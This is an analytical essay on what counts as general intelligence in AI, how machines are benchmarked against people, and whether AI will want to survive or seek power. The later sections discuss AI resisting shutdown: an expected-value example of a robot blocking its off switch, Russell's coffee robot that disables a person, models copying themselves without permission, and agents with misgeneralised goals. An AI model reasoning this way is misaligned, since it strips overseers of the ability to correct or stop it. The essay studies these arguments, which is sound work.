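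They also predict that specialists will outperform generalists, and say that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, supports their view. A later case involving Claude, which people also use to write letters and plan holidays, points the other way. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old.

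Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that such a model may consist of specialised parts, with each question going to the parts that suit it. They already make this exception for broad systems that do as well as specialists. But if every success counts as hidden specialisation, no result could show that a general system had outperformed specialised ones.

### What is left to disagree about

This disagreement is partly about terminology. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Many people would call such a machine an AGI, and an SAI would count as generally intelligent by a definition like Legg and Hutter's. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who think human intelligence is general may aim only to copy it. That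 is a good reason to choose the term carefully, but it has no bearing on what people or machines can do.

Whether people have general intelligence depends on the standard.

| What "general" means | Are people general? | What else is? |
|---|---|---|
| Best at every possible problem | No | Nothing, by the no-free-lunch theorem |
| Able to compute anything, with unlimited time and memory | Yes, roughly | Any ordinary computer |
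| Able to learn many kinds of tasks found in this world, including new ones | Yes, to a high degree | Animals and AI systems, to varying degrees |

Only the last of the three standards can separate a person from a 1980s home computer, so it is the most useful for arguments about strong AI. It also allows for weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that errors on some tasks don't by themselves show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score doesn't show that the system has it. The same applies to people, who can be poor at chess and still have general intelligence.

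The factual disagreements remain whatever words people use. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in the same month that agents able to do many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun didn't change his mind after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, and still pointed to physical tasks that any child learns and machines can't do.

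Researchers also don't know how quickly people's ability to learn declines as tasks become less like those evolution and culture prepared them for. They could measure this by building artificial worlds with regular but unfamiliar rules, such as the scrambled pictures, and counting how many examples people and programs need to learn them. If people soon needed thousands of times as many examples as a simple program, LeCun would be right that human learning is narrow, even within a regular world. If they fell only slightly behind, or caught up once they had pencil and paper, the result would favor Hassabis.

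## Measuring machines against people

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a test under stated conditions. To compare a machine with people, a tester has to choose the people, the tasks, and the time and tools each side may have. The tester also has to decide whether to measure the skills each side already has or how quickly it learns new ones. These choices can affect the result as much as the machine does. In the Turing test, one language model went from well below the human score to well above it when researchers changed its instructions.

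### The imitation game

In the original version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Researchers today usually have a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

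Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that their physical traits do not affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He worried more that the game was unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think well but still fail because it thinks very differently from a man. Turing called this a very strong objection, but thought it would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. A machine that adds perfectly would have to hide its skill to pass as a man. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

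Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models got background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also got a persona to play, a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine.

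| Machine | Students | Online recruits | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |

Interrogators would choose a perfect imitation of a person over a real person half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was prompted to adopt a persona, so it fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did.

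Turing's own forecast set a lower threshold. He expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would win at least 30% of the time. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 met this threshold with the online recruits and narrowly missed it with the students, while even ELIZA came within three percentage points of it with the online recruits.

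The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. They were also unusually accurate when they judged a player to be human for not knowing something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That ability matters a great deal for fraud, but five minutes of small talk covers very few of the goals a general intelligence should be able to reach.

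People do not always pass as human in a Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators who talked to one partner at a time judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time.

### Which people to compare with

LLaMa-3.1 lost to people when the judges were students but beat them when the judges were recruited online, so even the choice between two groups of English speakers with internet access can reverse a result. Most of humanity differs from both groups far more than the groups differ from each other. In 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and two psychologists cited a survey of leading psychology journals that found 96% of study participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. They called such people WEIRD, for Western,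 educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and warned that psychologists were treating them as typical of the species.

Tests of general intelligence in machines have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, and they explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which is more than a college degree requires. The sample questions are in English and ask about the Guardian Council of Iran, the "Big Five" personality traits and the poses of ancient Greek sculptures. A farmer who had never been to school would lose nearly all the marks for reading and writing, and many of those for mathematics and general knowledge. Almost everyone would agree that the farmer has general intelligence, so the score must partly measure schooling. The test also favours language models, which learn from an enormous amount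 of text written by people who went to school.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human-level" has no definite meaning because people differ so much in culture, education and the tools they can use. He calls it a "sociological comparison" rather than a definition. The objection is right about the phrase on its own, but a tester can fix the problem by naming the group and the conditions. Somebody could check whether a machine is as accurate as 200 Kenyan nurses working without phones, though the result wouldn't show how the machine compares with humanity as a whole.

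### Choosing the abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from a theory that psychologists developed to describe differences between people. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10 points.

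| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues still list GPT-5's 57% as the highest score, though developers have released much stronger models since. The figure is out of date as a measure of current AI, but it shows how much a score depends on which abilities are included. If the six missing abilities were added with equal weight and GPT-5 scored nothing on them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

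Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement that people often present as a technical matter. They contrast such definitions with a test proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical tasks out to measure only the mind, but it is hard to draw that line consistently. Their speed tests include reacting quickly to a signal and using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, and it is not obvious why drawing circles this way should count as mental if making coffee counts as physical. GPT-5 scored zero on both speed tests.

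### How weights decide the winner

Even testers who agree on the abilities have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose people score 50 on each of four abilities, and a machine scores 100, 90, 10 and 0. A tester who cares most about the machine's weak abilities might use weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, which give the machine

0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 = 32

| Weights | Machine | People |
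|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 68 | 50 |

Depending on how abilities are weighted, the same machine can rank equal to people, far below them or far above them. If it had scored above the human score of 50 on every ability, it would have ranked higher under any weights. Weights can change which side ranks higher only when each side is better at something, as has been true of people and every AI system so far.

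Adding up scores also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which may be wrong in practice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory would still earn 9 of the 20 points for those two abilities. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the plain average and proposes a score based on how balanced the abilities are. One simple alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then get 0% instead of 57%, because it scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

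The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to measure intelligence on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they reject the common picture in which AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level and then passes it. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to reach goals, and they argue that there are too many kinds of goals and surroundings to rank every mind from low to high. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one would give a very different number.

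Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can change a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image recognition program that recognised the original will mislabel the altered one. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, a mistake that might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make it, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

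Familiarity depends on who is judging. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that someone from a WEIRD society will find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbour's.

A single score works better for people than for machines because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one mental test will usually do fairly well on others, and psychologists call this overlap *g*, for general intelligence. They disagree about what causes it, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the statistics alone cannot show that it has a single cause. But the overlap is why an hour of puzzles can help predict how a person will do on other tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this research.

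Abilities in machines are correlated to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which a variety of AI abilities rose with the amount of computing power that developers used for training. But abilities can rise together and still be uneven. If one model scores 60 and 10 on two tests and its successor scores 90 and 40, both scores have risen by 30 points and the gap between them is still 50.

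An average hides differences in performance between jobs. If a company's AI agents succeed 80% of the time at one job and 20% at another, their average is 50%. A manager who knew only the average would trust the agents too little with the first job and too much with the second. Both success rates would also overstate the agents' ability if staff gave them only the tasks they seemed likely to manage.

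### Finished skill or speed of learning

Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one took a year to learn and the other took ten. Chen and colleagues consider them equally good players, and use the example to defend language models, which need far more data than a child does. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Most tests measure skill itself, which developers can produce with enough training data, much as a student can memorise the answers to an exam.

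"On the Measure of Intelligence" introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. A player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on very basic ideas, such as object permanence and symmetry. They avoid language and numerals, so schooling should matter less than in a test of general knowledge.

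*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded, scores each level by the number of actions the machine takes:

score for a level = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more because early ones are easy and a player might pass them by luck.

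ARC Prize set its human baseline by having members of the public play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, describes them as varied in age, income and education, and gives their basic pay as about $130 for 90 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

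ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. If three people finish a five-level game and seven abandon it after the third level, all playing as efficiently as the baseline, the scoring rules give the three 100% and the seven 40%, for an average of 58%. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 compared the method to p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until it gives the result one wants. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another post there, puts the human baseline on the previous version at around 50%. ARC Prize has a sensible reason to exclude games that nobody finishes, since they may simply be badly designed. But this removes the games that people find hardest without also removing the ones that machines find hardest.

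When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The latest list, ARC Prize's *Results*, has GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

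Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. People keep their train of thought between moves, so it seems fair to let a machine do the same. But the people Astra was compared with had nowhere to write notes.

Efficiency also depends on what the tester counts. ARC Prize counts moves but not thinking, so an hour of thought before each move doesn't lower a player's score. Astra was about twice as efficient as people in moves but far less efficient in money. The run used for that comparison cost about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished.

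Some of the learning may also have happened before the test. Google's Gemini 3 once used the right colour codes for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes or mentioned ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. The ARC-AGI-3 games that count towards official scores are private, which makes direct practice harder, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. People bring experience too, and some of those in San Francisco had probably played video games since childhood. Chollet's measure would ideally account for all this earlier experience, but nobody knows how to add it up for a person or a language model.

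ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. Success at one kind of puzzle can also be a poor predictor of success at the next. In November 2026, for example, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### The case that general intelligence has already arrived

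Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, thought the evidence was already clear. They asked that people hold machines to the same standard as each other. Nobody looks inside a friend's head to check that the friend understands. We judge by conversation and by how someone solves problems, and no single test decides it. An account by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, sets out the three levels of evidence they used:

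- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries

Chen and colleagues concluded that language models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the superhuman level, which hardly any person reaches. Later in the year, AI solved famous mathematical problems, which arguably put it at the superhuman level too in at least one field. They also argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every task. People have false memories and biases, and nobody thinks this means they lack general intelligence.

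They answered the objection that a machine has no body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only from its radio messages, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. In one of several reader replies on Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that these examples show at most that such beings are intelligent, not that they are generally intelligent. He also thought the serious argument for bodies is that a general intelligence has to get feedback on how its actions affect its surroundings and adapt. That is a better argument than one about arms and legs, but a system without a body can get feedback too, for instance from a proof checker.

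The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the comparison with people itself. In principle, an enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So it also matters how a system produces its answers. We know that other people have brains and childhoods like ours, and Maudlin thinks we are right to use this knowledge when we judge their intelligence. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if you know that somebody has filled the shop with convincing fakes.

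No real machine is such a table, because whoever wrote the table would need to know the answers already, and AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But Maudlin is right that we can draw different conclusions about a person and a machine from the same score. A person who passes a medical exam can almost certainly follow a conversation, remember it tomorrow and notice when a patient looks frightened. We know this from long experience of people, not from the exam. A machine needs a separate test for each of those abilities. This is a reason to test machines more widely than people, whether or not intelligence depends on how a system works inside.

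Vannacci (2026) makes a related but less convincing objection in *AI and the human mind*. Because nobody fully understands how the human mind works, he thinks we must explain what people do by their intelligence. But engineers built language models to predict text, and he thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. In his view, showing that a machine was generally intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain. By this standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text also doesn't explain how it finds a particular proof, just as knowing about natural selection doesn't explain how a mathematician finds one.

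In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that AI models get impressive results but deny that doing well on tests amounts to general intelligence, which they take to mean coping reliably with new situations. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They dismissed the proofs that language models had found by early 2026 as quick recombinations of known techniques for mostly obscure problems, but AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

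One study compared the judgement of people and language models by asking both to rate how reliable various news sources were. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. A test that scored only clear cases would not have shown this difference. Newer models may do better, but testers can find out only if they include questions that people would decline to answer and give marks for declining.

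## Predicting what a machine will want from what humans want

A test score measures a machine's abilities but doesn't show what it will try to do. Many people expect a strong AI to try to survive and gain power, because humans do. In January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and that evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), which quotes him, suggests that his view of evolution may be skewed.

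A machine could come to share these human wants for different reasons. Selection might shape the machine as it shaped us, the machine might need to survive to do something else, or it might pick up the wants from human writing. Ruling out one of these reasons doesn't rule out the other two.

### Drives that evolved

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people wrongly link intelligence with a drive to dominate. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Evolution gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun think these systems have no such instinct, and that engineers can give them any goals they like.

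Zador and LeCun think dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species, however, sometimes fight over females.

Animals such as the orangutan are good evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. But an orangutan with no interest in rank will still run from a fire, so these animals are no evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to survive. To argue that machines won't want to survive, Zador and LeCun rely entirely on the fact that machines did not evolve. That argument works only if a machine has no other way to acquire the desire.

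Selection could still shape what machines want, because it doesn't require biology. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, describes the optimists as fearing evolved aliens more than anything people build. But developers already copy the models that customers like and drop the rest. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and breeding has made some dogs very docile. If models ever copied themselves without permission, those best at it would become the most common, whatever their designers had intended.

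### The robot and the off switch

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) had already described how a machine that hadn't evolved could want to survive. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to get more resources, improve itself and protect its goal from changes. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

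In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and Bostrom calls his claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They would stop if the tax were abolished, whereas a drive like hunger returns whatever a person's plans are.

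When LeCun shared his article online in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a similar example, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct.

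As a milder case, suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The robot can prevent this by blocking the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.02.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.90.
- If it blocks the switch, it expects 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

So the robot blocks the switch. It would block it as long as doing so reduced its payoff by less than 0.10, which is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task.

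This result depends on several assumptions, above all that the robot plans ahead and values only the task. A robot that reacted to its surroundings without considering the future would not take the switch into account, and one that also cared about obeying people might leave it alone. The robot must also be able to block the switch and expect no punishment for doing so, and the task must go unfinished if the robot is off. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

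| Change to the example | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 | Block it |
| Another robot would finish the task | 1.00 | 0.98 | Leave it |
| Blocking the switch carries a penalty of 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Leave it |
| The robot has 365 tasks to do, and a shutdown would be permanent | 328.50 | 364.98 | Block it |
| The owner would use the switch only if finishing the task would do harm, which the robot counts as −1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Leave it |

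LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup, but a robot that has to deliver a cup every day for a year has 365 times as much to lose. His main reply was that designers would add safeguards, like the penalty in the table. He said that building a powerful machine without them would be as stupid as building a car without brakes.

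Russell answered that designers choose bad objectives all the time. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many exceptions to write them all into an objective. For example, a penalty for blocking the switch would not stop a robot from hiding from its owner.

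Russell would rather have machines that are uncertain about what people want. The robot in the last row of the table is a simple example. It treats its owner's decision to switch it off as a sign that finishing the task would do harm, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. But this works only if the robot cares about the harm and trusts the owner's judgement.

Zador objected that killing people is rarely the best plan, because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

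Russell is right that a machine can have a reason to survive without having evolved, so the evolved-drives argument fails as a general reassurance. But his example doesn't show how often real machines will be like his robot. That depends on what their designers put into them, which human evolution doesn't help us predict. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell was not.

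### From useful goals to pursued goals

Almost everyone would find more money useful, but few people rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to point out a gap in Bostrom's thesis. Even if power would help an agent reach most of its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because it has other goals that power would harm, or it may pursue only a little. Thorstad would like to be paid every month but has no wish to rule the world. The fear that AI will disempower humanity requires many AI systems to want power enough to accept disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't show this.

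One of these arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, an agent with more options can do better under most possible sets of goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can settle into one of two states. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst, and shutting down comes first in only two of them, so four of the six agents avoid shutdown. If the room had 99 states, 99% of the possible agents would avoid it.

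Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that engineers give the agent instead of a single shutdown state. In every state the agent does something like counting sheep, and once it enters Dreamland it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there, so making AI safe would be easy. Turner could answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that answer, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Similarly, counting the designs in the space of possible minds does not reveal which ones engineers will build.

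The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that it would tend to leave less to chance and to keep its current desires. But an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the finding about desires. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that being good at choosing means to your ends does not require you to keep the same ends.

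Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He proves that, in a precise sense, power is useful for most goals, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease might prefer a laboratory to a television station, while someone who wants to win an election would prefer the station. Knowing that both want power would not help us predict either choice. But control of the whole country would help both of them. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

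Human behaviour gives little reassurance about what a machine will want. Most people have never had a realistic chance of absolute power, so the fact that they don't pursue it is weak evidence about what they would do if they had one. Expecting similar restraint from a machine also assumes that the values and laws that keep people from robbing banks would work on it.

### Evolution as a model of training

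People also use evolution to predict whether a machine will have the goals its designers intended. Engineers choose how to score a neural network's behaviour rather than programming it line by line, and a training program adjusts the network until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns that the network might end up pursuing a goal of its own that matched the score during training but differs from it elsewhere.

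"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to find its way to the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that something like this happened to humans. Evolution favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but few people care how common their genes are, and many decide not to have children. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. They call this an "evocative analogy" and admit in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

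Pope (2023) examined the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was mainly disputing the prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable while its goals go wrong, as some people think happened when humans developed culture. Evolution shapes minds indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, during which evolution takes a single step. Most of what people learn is lost when they die, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself at every step and keeps the result.

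Pope also thinks the comparison with the maze is wrong. The agent in the maze learned in one place and then acted in another. But people alive today learned what to want in a modern world with contraceptives, not on the prehistoric savanna, so they are more like new agents trained in a new maze.

This is a good description of what people learn, but not of what they inherit. A taste for sugar evolved when sweet food was scarce and now leads people to overeat. Genes were selected in one environment and now operate in another, much as the agent was trained in one environment and used in another. So Hubinger and colleagues' comparison still works for inherited tastes, but a trained network has nothing quite like them.

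Other writers defend arguments from evolution more broadly. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because a past case nearly always has some cause that the new one lacks. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. In that account, animals pass information to the next generation only through genes, but young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from adults. Pope's contrast between evolution and AI training may also be weaker for modern AI, because a model can now write thousands of words of reasoning before training adjusts it once, and so does more of its reasoning between updates than earlier models did.

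*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite conclusion from the analogy. By evolution's measure, human intelligence has been an enormous success, since there are far more people than there ever were ape ancestors. But this success came before reliable contraception, and birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in much of the world. A designer who wanted as many descendants as possible would not be satisfied with a record that was good until recently.

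None of these replies shows that a trained network is as likely as a human brain to end up with the wrong goal, and to find that out we have to look at trained networks. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as it could, then cleared whole forests in new environments. These agents are better evidence than human evolution that training can produce unintended goals, though Thorstad notes that they were very simple systems.

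### How individual people come to care

In 2022, Turner and Pope proposed studying how each person acquires values during their lifetime, an approach known as shard theory. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with learning within a human lifetime. The approach has a practical advantage, according to Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, because scientists can observe people learning and run experiments on them today, but nobody can measure all the selection pressures on our ancestors.

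A parent's love for a child is a good example of what these researchers want to explain. Genes can't contain a description of a particular child, so they must supply something cruder, such as a good feeling when a baby smiles, and the parent must learn the rest. Some people also come to care deeply about animals, which have hardly any power over them. If scientists knew how this happens, engineers might be able to train a powerful machine to care about people in a similar way.

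People have instincts for empathy because evolution favoured them. Machines did not evolve, but engineers could in principle still give them empathy, because copying a process doesn't require repeating the history that produced it. Engineers would first have to understand the process, though, and neuroscientists are a long way from fully explaining how people come to love each other.

People may also treat each other well partly because they are about equally strong. A person who could destroy anyone who disagreed with them might not grow up kind. Parents have nearly complete power over small children and usually love them, so equality can't be the whole explanation. But people who love their dogs often eat factory-farmed pigs, so human concern for weaker beings is an unreliable guide to how a stronger machine would treat us.

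*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* includes the worry that similar conditions might produce many different sets of values, and that a world ideal by one set could be terrible by another. The paper's reply is that Pope wants to work out how human values form and recreate only the important part inside an AI, rather than rerun evolution and hope for the best.

*Alignment is social* (2025) looks to society, rather than the individual, to explain why people behave well. On this view, every human society's basic problem is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. LeCun similarly told Russell that people correct each other's values through education and laws. If so, a study of how one brain learns would leave out much of what makes people behave well. A machine might also respond differently to the same laws, because a prison sentence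 would do little to deter a program with a thousand copies.

Individual learning is still a better guide to training than evolution is, because researchers can test their conclusions. But children raised in the same family can turn out kind or cruel, so even a human upbringing does not reliably produce kindness.

### Preferences learned from human writing

In 2012, Bostrom suggested that we could predict a machine's motives if it inherited them from a person, as a copied brain would. Language models may inherit some human motives less directly, by learning to predict what people write. Although a model has never been hungry or afraid, its training text includes millions of descriptions of both.

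*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. The study used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". It showed 23 models many pairs of these and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. It also swapped the order within pairs, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

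They then gave each event a value that best explained the choices. In their formula, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

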